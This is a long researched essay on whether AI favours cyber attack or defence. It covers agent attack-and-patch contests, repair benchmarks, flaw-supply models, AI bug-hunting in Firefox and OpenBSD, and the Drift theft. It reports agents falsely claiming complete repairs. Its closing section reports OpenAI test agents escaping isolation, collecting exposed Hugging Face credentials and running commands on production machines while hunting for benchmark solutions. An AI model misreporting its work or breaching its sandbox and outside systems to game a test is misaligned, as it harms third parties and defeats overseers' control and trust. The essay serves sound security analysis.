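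Adjusting a defender's behavior after deployment may avoid some retraining. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) compares two ways of making a defender follow preset priorities. Adjusting the trained policy's choices during use worked across attacker strategies and on networks of 16 to 61 hosts. Building the priorities into the reward during training failed on larger networks.

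Attackers that learn expose weaknesses that scripted attackers miss. *Trident* trains a language model to write attack programs, rewarding those that work against a live defender. It systematically compromised leading defenders from two simulators, using sequences of actions that scripted attackers had not found. By contrast, *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) reports that one leading defender's performance carries over when attackers change their behaviour. But the same paper notes that researchers have paid far less attention to learning attackers than to defence, so few AI defenders have been tested against one.

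### Which attackers learn between rounds

Fortuna's second premise describes a repeated game, but most of these experiments repeat very little.

| Contest | What the attacker can learn from | How the defender can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Earlier rounds and rivals' patches | New patches in later rounds |
| Balassone and colleagues | The current 15-minute match | Changes during the match |
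| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, defended runs | The current session, up to about 12 hours | Changes during the session |
| Lee and colleagues | Nothing, because it follows a script | Other actions from a fixed policy |
| *Trident* | Rewards from earlier attacks | Other actions from a fixed policy |
| *Adaptive Cyber-Defense* | Training against the defender | Retraining once the attacker has learned |

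In the contests between language models, an attacker could change its methods during a match but did not attack the same defence again using what it had learned. The results may therefore understate the danger, since Jain and colleagues' prompt-injection attacker depended heavily on learning from its earlier attempts. But a defender that remembered earlier matches would also improve. On the company network, for example, it could have changed the monitoring system's password before the next attack. The experiments do not show which side would gain more from repeated matches.

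Static ranges leave out the defender's response. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the British government, acknowledged in spring 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize attackers for setting off alerts. A high score on those ranges was therefore evidence that a model could break into an unattended network. The results with Opus 4.6 suggest that a defender can slow such an attacker considerably, but that one forgotten password can undo much of the defender's work.

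## Software repairs tested by an attacker who reads the patch

The defending agents in the network contests mostly changed passwords, firewall rules and other settings. When the flaw is in a program's code, the defender has to rewrite that code, and an attacker can then study the new version. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI agents exploit and repair the same flaws, first in single attempts at each task and then in repeated rounds between an attacker and a defender.

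### Flaws with no published solution

Most tests of this kind use flaws that are already public. A model may have seen the official patch or a working exploit in training, so a success may reflect memory rather than skill. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this problem on a public benchmark of 300 flaws in C and C++ programs. About 25% of the agents' patches were so close to the developers' own that the researchers classed them as memorised, although an agent could also have found an obvious fix on its own.

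Heldt and colleagues therefore built five test environments with no public solution, labelled A, B, C, D0 and D1. Four are based on flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, and the fifth is a variant of a protocol that they constructed. They reported the real flaws privately and ran the tests before anyone had published a description or a fix. They chose software they knew well enough to judge a repair, so the five environments are not a random sample.

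Seven systems supplied both attacks and repairs:

- Claude Opus 5, in the harness Claude Code
- GPT-5.6 Sol and a second OpenAI configuration called Daybreak Blue, in Codex
- Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.3, in OpenCode

Each agent had up to three hours to submit either an exploit or a patch. Fixed scoring programs, not language models, scored each submission from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A patch also had to keep the software's normal functions working.

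### One attempt on each side

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three.

| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

The sign of the balance also depended on the system, mostly because attack scores varied so much. Averaged over the environments, repair scores ranged only from 0 to 0.32. The four systems that did better at attack than at repair had attack scores between 0.52 and 0.60. The three that did better at repair had attack scores of 0.13 or less, so their positive balance came from weak attacks rather than strong repairs.

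A larger comparison used 209 memory-safety flaws that were already public. Here each attempt either passed or failed.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs that succeeded | Repair minus attack, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |

Many of the flaws come from the same software projects. After allowing for this, the 95% interval for GPT-5.3-Codex runs from −1.8 to +15.1 points, so its lead in repair may be due to chance. The two deficits are statistically clearer. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. This fits the results on the simulated networks, where a stronger model helped the attacker much more than the defender, but the comparison covers only two models.

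Whether a model does better at attack or repair also depends on the kind of flaw. In a use-after-free flaw, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 use-after-free flaws but repaired only 11, while GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 14 and repaired 14. Of 30 flaws that let a program write outside the memory set aside for it, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 23 and repaired 29. Repair also scored higher than attack in two separate collections of cryptographic tasks, by 0.60 and 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale.

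None of these differences compares attack and defense on a common scale, because an exploit and a patch have to meet different conditions. For the 209 public flaws, a patch passed if the program still compiled and the exploit's visible effects stopped. The program did not have to keep all its functions or resist a second exploit, so the number of good repairs was probably lower than the number that passed.

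### Why one open route is enough

An attacker can defeat a patch with a single input that still causes the harm, so a complete repair has to prevent the harm on every input and still return the right result for every legitimate one.

Suppose a program stores user names in a block of 64 bytes. A copying routine writes the name into the block and adds a zero byte to mark its end. The routine never checks the length, so an attacker who enters a 100-byte name on the login page overwrites whatever lies next to the block. A defender could respond in several ways:

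- A check on the login page that rejects names over 63 bytes stops the known exploit. But a feature for importing accounts uses the same routine, and anyone who reads the patch can see that only the login page has a check.
- A check inside the copying routine protects every part of the program that uses it. It has to be exact, because a limit of 64 bytes would leave no room for the zero byte.
- A check that rejects names over 20 bytes is safe, but it locks out customers with long names.

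The first patch blocks the known exploit, while an exact check in the routine removes the cause. Repairing the routine takes one correct check, but the alternative is to protect every part of the program that uses it. If five parts use it, and an agent has an independent 90% chance of protecting each one correctly, it protects all five 59% of the time.

This difficulty differs from the one in Fortuna's argument, because a model trained on thousands of such flaws would still have to cover every input, even if it found nothing unfamiliar in the program. But software gives the defender an opportunity that a phishing filter lacks, since fixing the cause of a flaw can stop attacks nobody has thought of yet.

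Human developers make the same mistakes. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, that let a malicious archive place a file outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path began with the folder's path. This stopped the reported attack, but when the chosen folder was `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` still passed because its path began with the same characters. The developers corrected this more than nine years later by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

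### The attacker's 115 wins

In the repeated contest, Heldt and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol on both sides. The agents' sessions and changes to the software carried over from one round to the next. The defender could see the attacker's exploits, and the attacker could see the defender's patch and, when available, the exploit that started the contest. Letting the attacker see the patch is realistic for open-source software, whose patches are public.

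In one round that the researchers examined closely, the defender changed the code and a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. The attacker then read the patch, and a later test showed that an attack succeeded. Heldt and colleagues withhold the technical details because the flaws are still secret. In the user name example, the attacker would have read the new check on the login page and then tried the import feature.

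The defender moved first and submitted changed code in 117 rounds. The attacker won 115 of them, and both of the defender's wins came in environment A.

The attacker did not necessarily bypass a working repair in all 115 of its wins, because a round also counted as a win if the patch stopped the program from compiling or broke one of its functions. The researchers reviewed only five rounds closely enough to establish the state of the patch, so the number of true bypasses is unknown. Twenty-five of the rounds took place in environments C and D0, where all seven systems had scored zero for repair in single attempts, so the attacker may have had few working repairs to bypass there.

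Environment A is more informative. In a separate experiment there, GPT-6 Sol got full marks for repair and zero for attack in all three measured pairs, yet the attacker won 47 of 49 rounds in the repeated contest. The two experiments used different models, so the change of format may not explain the whole difference. The rounds are also not independent, because they belong to continuing sessions in which an agent that has misunderstood a flaw may lose many rounds for the same reason. The result of 115 out of 117 rounds is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from separate contests would be.

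Heldt and colleagues also looked at 524 periods of defensive work in which the code stayed the same between tests and the original exploit had already failed. At least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of them (18%). This is better evidence of incomplete repairs than the win count, because compilation failures cannot explain it. But the periods include unfinished work as well as submitted patches, and they are not independent either. In the other 432, none of the additional exploits tested worked, though a more persistent attacker might have found one that did.

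### Attacking a patch until the attacks stop

Iranmanesh and colleagues distinguish bypasses from broken repairs more clearly. They gave agents 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. One agent wrote an exploit, a second patched the program until that exploit failed, and the first then attacked the patched version. The researchers counted an exploit as a bypass only if it worked when their software ran it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, played both roles.

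The attacker got past the first successful patch in 41 of the 101 runs. Each bypass became a new requirement for the defender, and the cycle could repeat up to four times. In 95 of the 99 runs that reached this stage, the attacker eventually failed to find another bypass. In the other four, the attacker was still finding bypasses at the four-cycle limit. Nobody checked how different the exploits were, so some of the 41 may have been the same trick with minor changes.

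These runs contain many more lasting repairs than the contest in Heldt and colleagues' study. The defenders had a specific report of where the flaw was, and the flaws were public, so the model might have remembered the fixes. The attacker also had a limited budget, and its failure to break a repair did not prove that the repair was complete. When the researchers tested the final patches on attacks they had written separately, only 76 of the 101 programs stopped every attack that the official patch stops, compared with 65 after a single repair attempt without an opponent.

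Practising against an attacker improved the repairs and never lowered a program's score on these separate tests. The improvement was larger on attacks that even the official patches had missed, where the average share blocked rose from 42% to 63%. The practice also raised the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09.

For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers found at least one attack that survived the official patch. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, cites an estimate that only about 7% of security patches fail to fix their target fully and another 5% introduce new flaws. The two figures cover different software, but a deliberate search for bypasses should also find more gaps. To compare AI with human developers fairly, researchers would have to attack both sets of patches equally hard.

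Shen and colleagues tested patches against generated variants of the original exploit instead of an adaptive attacker. They also ran harmless inputs to check that the patched program still produced the right output. Patches from the three best agents stopped the original exploit in 97% to 98% of 213 tasks. They stopped every variant in 76% to 82% of tasks, and both stopped every variant and preserved the program's behaviour in only 57% to 59%.

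In half of the failures that Shen and colleagues examined for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the patch added a check near the point where the program crashed, like the check on the login page. The benchmark deliberately uses flaws whose cause lies elsewhere in the code, so its failure rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary flaws. The benchmark is also a static test, though much broader than replaying a single exploit.

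The full test also shows progress between models more clearly than the original exploit alone. In the same harness, GPT-5 stopped the original exploit in 96% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 98%. On the full test, GPT-5 solved 42% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58%.

### False claims of a complete repair

An incomplete patch does less harm if the agent reports that it is incomplete. Heldt and colleagues compared agents' final reports with the external scores in a sample of their records. In the nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 repair records with a known score, and nine of those claims were false. In the cryptographic tasks, one of five such claims was false.

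A claim counted as false if the patch got less than full marks, so some of these patches may have fallen only slightly short. Language models read and classified the reports, and two such readings agreed on 82% of decisions. Heldt and colleagues do not conclude that the agents meant to deceive. An agent can make a false claim in good faith if its patch passes its own tests but those tests cover only the exploit it already knows.

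The blog post *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) found the same problem in a small test of five models on 20 flaws in Python software. In JupyterHub, a system for shared programming notebooks, GPT-5.4 mini found the right file and correctly suspected an overly broad exception to a security check, but it removed the wrong exception and left the dangerous one. The patched program passed all its existing tests, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to doubt the patch.

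Asking agents to check their work more carefully has not solved this. Heldt and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol either a general instruction to review its repair or a structured set of review steps. The structured steps raised the score of one of nine matched repairs from 0 to 0.83 and made no difference to the other eight. In one run, the agent withdrew its mistaken verdict that the program had no flaw, but the patch it then wrote still scored zero. Hints about where the flaw was also improved only one of nine repairs.

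### Finding the flaw as well

In all these tests, somebody told the agent that a flaw existed, and often roughly where. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) removes that help. The researchers inserted new flaws into real open-source programs to create 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness. The agent receives the code and a description of what an attacker might be able to do, but isn't told which weakness is present or how many places contain it. To pass, it has one hour to block the researchers' exploits while keeping the program's existing tests passing.

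The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passed 64%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 58% at about four cents per attempt, cheap enough for a company to audit its code routinely. The agents did about as well on the 150 tasks the researchers keep private as on the public ones, so leaked solutions probably don't explain the scores.

These are high scores for agents that also had to find the flaw, but CWE-bench doesn't include an attacker who reads the patch. Its designers reviewed each task by hand and added exploits where they noticed that an incomplete repair could pass. Some of the passing patches would probably still fail against an attacker like the one in Iranmanesh and colleagues' study, but nobody has yet published a test of this.

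With four attempts per task, Opus 5.5 produced at least one passing patch for 79% of tasks. But Saghir's asymmetry implies that it is easier to confirm that an exploit works than that a patch is complete. A defender with four patches may not know which one to use, and the agents' own reports are unreliable. The defender can attack each patch before choosing, as Iranmanesh and colleagues did, but may still choose a flawed patch if the attack misses the flaw.

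## Firefox and OpenBSD: whether the supply of software flaws runs out

An attacker who gets past one repair has found one more flaw in the program. Fortuna's third premise is that there will always be another, but for software this depends on how many flaws a program contains and how quickly its developers add new ones. The long public records of OpenBSD and Firefox help to test the premise. OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have prioritized security since the 1990s, and Firefox is Mozilla's web browser.

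### Few flaws or many

Suppose a program's developers repair 20 flaws this year, while an attacker secretly knows of one. If the program started the year with 50 flaws and both sides found theirs at random, there would be a 40% chance that the repairs removed the attacker's flaw. If it started with 10,000, the chance would be 0.2%. At the same pace, the developers could repair all 50 flaws within three years, leaving the attacker none, but 30 years of work would remove only 6% of the 10,000.

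Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* gave an early argument for the pessimistic view. His data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. If they do, finding and repairing flaws does little to make the software safer.

Mozilla took the opposite view in April 2026 in *The zero-days are numbered*, which claims that "the defects are finite" and that developers will soon be able to find them all. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists.) But a finite number of flaws can still be large, so the claim depends on how fast developers can find them and how many new ones they add in the meantime.

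### When the stock falls

Let S be the number of unrepaired flaws in a program's current version. Each month, new code adds b flaws, and the developers find and repair a fraction d of the stock. The monthly change is

b − d × S,

so the stock falls as long as S is above b/d, and then levels off there. With 1,000 flaws, 10 new ones a month and a repair rate of 1%, the stock stays at 1,000. If AI raises the repair rate to 10%, the developers repair 100 flaws in the first month. The stock drops to about 354 after a year and eventually settles near 100.

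Attackers search the same code. If they find a fraction a of the flaws they don't yet know each month, the chance that they find a particular flaw before the developers repair it is about

a / (a + d).

The table starts with a = 0.1% and d = 1%. "Faster" means ten times as fast.

| Situation | Flaws in the program | Flaws attackers find per month | Unrepaired flaws attackers know |
|---|---|---|---|
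| Before AI | 1,000 | 0.9 | 91 |
| Both sides faster, first month | 1,000 | 9 | 91 |
| Both sides faster, long run | 100 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Only developers faster, long run | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Only attackers faster, long run | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| Both faster and twice as many new flaws, long run | 200 | 1.8 | 18 |

If AI helps both sides equally, attackers gain at first because the old flaws are still there. In the long run, attackers find new flaws no faster than before AI, and developers remove each one ten times sooner, so attackers have a tenth as many to use at any time. If developers get AI a year before attackers do, the early danger is smaller, because attackers start by finding about three flaws a month instead of nine.

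In this model, the stock of flaws never reaches zero because new code keeps adding them. The third premise therefore still holds in a weak form, but attackers may have to wait much longer for a flaw they can use.

The model's least realistic assumption is that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice people find the easy ones first, so reports can become rare while many difficult flaws remain. A new search method may then make some of those easy to find. If attackers and developers use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. But if attackers have a method that the developers lack, the developers may fix hundreds of flaws without fixing the ones that attackers use.

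### OpenBSD's old code

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested Rescorla's conclusion on OpenBSD. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and used the code's history to find when each one was introduced. Eighty-seven were already in the first version they studied. At least 61% of the final version's code had not changed since that first version, so the old code still strongly affected the system's security.

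Reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. The decline was also slow, since half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. One statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in the original code, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. The expected time between reports rose from about 20 days to 42 days. These estimates are fragile because, of the seven models Ozment and Schechter tried, only this one fitted the data acceptably.

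Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

A later study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues, traced 263 flaws in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Known flaws per line of code generally fell in both programs. The figure for newly written code rose and fell without a clear trend, so developers were removing old flaws but not reliably adding fewer new ones. In the model, d × S was greater than b, but b was not falling.

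Shi and colleagues also counted the flaws present at each date that people found only later. OpenBSD averaged 3.86 per million lines of code and Firefox averaged 45.94. Firefox's figure may be higher partly because more people search it for flaws. The newest versions of both programs look safer than they are because people have had little time to find their flaws.

In April 2026 an AI system found a flaw in OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model, which Anthropic considered unusually good at computer security. Anthropic describes the flaw, since repaired, as the oldest the model had found. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* explains that the flaw combined two bugs in the code for TCP, a basic internet protocol. *Claude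 Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that an attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP.

The flaw dates from around the start of Ozment and Schechter's study, so it was in the code while reports were declining. This shows that a falling rate of reports measures what people can find with the methods of the time. The flaw doesn't refute the study's result, since Ozment and Schechter estimated that about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered, and one old flaw is weak evidence of how many others there are.

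### Firefox in 2026

The first large AI search of Firefox used Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* states that the findings included 22 security flaws, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. Mozilla's engineers began adding fixes to the code within hours, and Firefox 148 fixed all 22 security flaws.

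The next search, with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, led Mozilla to fix 271 security flaws in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of these flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

| Source of the flaws fixed in April | Number |
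|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |

Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until it fails. Mozilla had used it heavily for years, yet Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox that were 15 and 20 years old. These flaws were present for most or all of the period that Shi and colleagues studied, so their figure for undiscovered flaws was too low. They had warned that it might be too low for recent versions.

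The rise from 22 flaws to 271 can't be due to the new model alone. Between the two searches, Mozilla built its own harness that let a model write and run test cases, and used it on many files in parallel. Most of the flaws cause memory errors, which a program can detect automatically. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who had seen fewer than 15 false positives. Developers of software whose flaws are harder to confirm would probably have to spend more time checking reports.

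Mozilla gives a high rating to flaws that ordinary browsing could trigger, and it judges memory errors by the kind of crash they cause, without building an exploit. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could take over Firefox with that flaw. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, so some clearly are exploitable. But Firefox runs website code in a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to run code there and another to escape. If there are 100 flaws of the first kind and 20 of the second, and any two work together, there are 2,000 possible pairs. Removing 90% of each kind leaves 20 pairs.

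Mozilla also made a repair that blocked a whole group of attacks. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their properties. Mozilla froze the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser instead of fixing each case. Its logs show that the AI models tried this route many times in 2026 and failed. A change like this reduces both the stock and the inflow of flaws, because it stops some that nobody has found and some that nobody has written yet. The freeze is some of the best evidence against the third premise, although it closes only one route.

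### Whether the flaws are becoming rarer

Mozilla had not found all the hidden flaws in Firefox by May, and later searches have continued to find more. In November, after Mozilla had spent months searching with other models, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also suggested fixes and that Mozilla had begun to distribute updates. The count of 81 comes from OpenAI and does not show how many of the flaws were serious or how many came from code written since April.

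The fall from 271 to 81 fits a shrinking stock of flaws, but it could also mean that OpenAI searched less of the code or used less computing power. Mozilla's advisories can't settle the question either. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many internally found memory flaws under one public identifier but now publishes a separate advisory for each. The number of advisories could therefore rise even if there were fewer flaws.

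One way to estimate how many flaws remain is to have two models search the same version independently and count the flaws that both find. If one finds 100, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the second model has found 40% of the first one's flaws. If it has found the same share of all flaws, the program has 80 / 0.4, or 200, in total. With only four on both lists, the estimate is 2,000. The method needs independent searches, and similar models will probably find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low. OpenAI's 81 flaws cannot be used this way, because a list of previously unknown flaws omits any that an earlier search also found.

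Running the same model with the same budget on each new version would also help, particularly if the researchers counted flaws in old and new code separately. A decline in the flaws found in old code would support Mozilla's view that developers can exhaust the existing stock. The number found in new code would show how many flaws attackers could still expect in the long run.

### Old versions and new code

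A patch removes a flaw from the latest version, but users stay exposed until they update. Shi and colleagues could not measure how long users took to update because vendors generally do not know when each user does. For Firefox itself, a patch was almost always available by the time a flaw became public.

A patch can also help an attacker find the flaw it fixes. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language article *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla saw signs that GLM-5.3 could use a patch to attack older versions of Firefox. The time between a patch's release and a working exploit is getting shorter.

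Suppose that every three days, half of the users who still have the old version update. If an exploit takes 30 days to develop, 0.1% of users are still exposed when it is ready. If it takes a week, 20% are, and if it takes a day, 79% are. A developer who repairs 400 flaws in a month also publishes up to 400 clues for attacking people who haven't updated. Finding flaws faster can therefore make the current version safer but old versions more dangerous.

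Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect these users, although it published a few early in May to show other developers what the models could find. Keeping reports private helps less when the patch itself reveals the flaw. In September, as Braun and Kerschbaumer describe, Mozilla also moved to a faster release cycle, which gets fixes to users sooner. Neither measure helps the owner of an old phone or router whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. The flaws in that device remain, no matter how many the manufacturer fixes in newer devices.

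New code also limits how far the stock of flaws can fall. Mozilla warns that AI-assisted programming could make software too complex for people to understand, and that flaws might then become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. In the model above, doubling the inflow of new flaws doubles the long-run stock. Mozilla plans to scan each change as it enters the code, which would cancel that doubling if it caught half of the new flaws before release.

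And even a browser without flaws would not protect an employee whom an attacker persuades to hand over a password.

### Who benefits, and when

Mozilla expects AI to be frightening for defenders in the short term and very good for them in the long term. It argues that attackers have had the advantage because they could spend months of expert work to find a single flaw, while developers had to protect the entire program. Automatic tools such as fuzzing missed many flaws that a skilled person could find. If AI makes all of these easy to find, developers can remove them in bulk, and patient attackers lose their advantage.

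This argument depends on AI finding the same kinds of flaw that people can find. Some commentators expect future models to discover kinds that people can't understand. Mozilla disagrees, because programmers design software like Firefox in separate parts so that people can reason about it. Mozilla also says that an elite researcher could have found every flaw discovered so far. That record is reasonable evidence about current models, but it is easier to judge that someone could have found a flaw after seeing it. The 20-year-old flaw in Firefox also shows that people can miss a findable flaw for decades.

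Mozilla also has advantages that many defenders lack, including the more than 100 people who contributed code to its repairs. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the flaws it had found in various programs were still unrepaired. This is partly because the findings were recent, but finding flaws faster doesn't reduce the stock if nobody has time to repair them. If the developers in the model can repair only 40 flaws a month, the stock after a year is 640 instead of 354, however many they find.

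Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to Mythos Preview. According to Schneier on Security, about 50 organisations received it first, including Microsoft, Apple and other makers of important software. The model described above suggests that such a delay can prevent some of the initial harm if the organisations fix flaws in that time and users install the fixes. The delay helps small developers less if they don't have access, and it ends when attackers get a similar model. Signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit Firefox patches suggest that this took only about six months for some tasks.

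*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers the wider question of whether AI favours attack or defence. Lohn collects nine arguments for an advantage on each side. Attackers need only one success and can choose their target and timing, while defenders must keep systems reliable and deal with more bureaucracy. However, defenders decide how their networks are built, can watch what happens on them and can recover from damage, and an attacker may have to get through several layers of protection. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so no single answer applies to all cyber conflict. He describes his assessments as preliminary.

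His list includes both finding flaws and running a network, and AI may affect the two differently. A developer can remove a flaw from Firefox without having to recognise an unfamiliar attack, so the fourth premise, that defenders need AI to generalise more than attackers do, matters little there. Both sides search the same code, and the developer can start before release. A hospital that runs an old version of the software has none of these advantages, and its short term lasts until it can install the patches or replace the machines.

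## Two intrusions of 2026: Drift and Hugging Face

Many intrusions depend on people and stolen passwords as much as on software flaws. In April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, after spending six months winning its developers' trust. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after thousands of attempts, most of which failed. Fortuna's fourth premise is that attackers need AI only to scale up a human idea. The Drift thieves carried out a human idea with no reported help from AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human plan to scale up.

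### Six months of preparation

Drift is an exchange that runs on Solana, a public blockchain. It holds customers' money in programs called vaults, and members of a Security Council can change how the exchange works by signing transactions. Most public information about the theft comes from Drift's own investigation, and Drift has an interest in describing the thieves as exceptionally skilled because it lost its customers' money.

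Coinspeaker's *Drift Says $270M Crypto Hack Was a Six-Month North Korean Intelligence Operation* (2026) reports that the attackers first made contact at a large cryptocurrency conference in autumn 2025, claiming to represent a trading firm that wanted to connect its business to Drift. They knew the technology well and had employment histories and professional contacts that could pass a background check. They discussed trading strategies with Drift's contributors on Telegram for months. Around the turn of the year, they opened a vault on Drift and deposited more than $1 million of their own. In February and March they met contributors in person again, in several countries.

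By then the contributors had no reason to distrust files from the firm. According to U.Today's *'Terrifying': Solana Founder Reacts to One of Biggest DeFi Hacks in History* (2026), one of them copied a code repository that probably exploited a known flaw in two popular code editors. Another installed a fake app through TestFlight, Apple's service for testing unreleased software.

Highload's *Хакери готувались півроку, витратили на обман $1 млн*, a Ukrainian article based on CoinDesk's reporting, adds two steps. Members of the Security Council signed transactions that looked routine but gave the attackers administrative powers. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid until someone submits it, so attackers can collect signatures well before they need them. The attackers also created a token and traded it among themselves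 to push up its price. Drift's system then accepted the token as collateral, and the attackers borrowed real assets against it.

On 1 April the attackers emptied the vaults in under a minute, then deleted their chats and malware. Drift froze the exchange and removed the compromised wallets from its group of signers. Estimates of the loss range from $270 million to $280 million.

Drift attributes the theft to UNC4736, a group linked to the North Korean state. The people at the conferences were not North Korean, so the attribution depends on other evidence. Highload reports that money for the preparations came from wallets linked to a 2024 theft from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency company. Two firms that trace stolen cryptocurrency also found that the laundering matched North Korean methods. Highload calls the attribution highly probable.

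### What a detector could have seen at Drift

The table lists points at which an automated defender had something to check. The last column is an inference from the accounts of the theft, because testing a detector would require Drift's own records.

| Stage | What the defender could check | Would it have looked unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and chats | Identities and work histories | No, it looked like ordinary business |
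| Funding | Links to wallets from earlier thefts | No, if someone had already marked those wallets |
| Code repository | Whether the editor had a known flaw | No |
| New token | Who was trading it, and for how long | No, traders have long faked demand this way |
| Signed transactions | Which powers each one granted | Perhaps, because such changes are rare |
| Withdrawals | Size and speed | Yes, but with less than a minute to react |

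The first stage is the hardest for a detector because the attackers' behaviour was in distribution. Coinspeaker points out that the contacts followed the usual pattern for a new trading partner, so nothing in them would have seemed anomalous. The attackers had spent six months and a large deposit on looking normal. Training on more messages would not have helped, because an honest firm would have sent much the same ones. Fortuna's first premise, that models fail on unfamiliar tasks, doesn't cover this problem.

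The later stages gave an automated defender a better chance. A program can identify the powers a transaction grants without knowing anything about who requested it. If every transaction granting new powers had been delayed by a day, someone could have questioned it. Limiting each vault's payouts to 5% of its funds per hour would have cut a $280 million loss to $14 million in the first hour, although attackers with administrative powers might have removed the limit first.

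The theft also complicates Fortuna's conclusion that AI defenders need human partners. Drift's contributors had met the attackers and talked to them for months, yet still opened their files. The people whose job was to approve important changes also signed the changes used in the theft.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet. After the agents reached the internet, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

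Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

Hugging Face knew none of this at the time. It later reconstructed the attack partly from logs it recovered from an outside server the agents had used as a base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the number of recovered actions per day.

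| Date in July | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | The agents set up a base on the outside server |
| 10 | 1,135 | They collect Hugging Face passwords and access keys that users had exposed |
| 11 | 7,677 | They run their first commands on Hugging Face's production machines |
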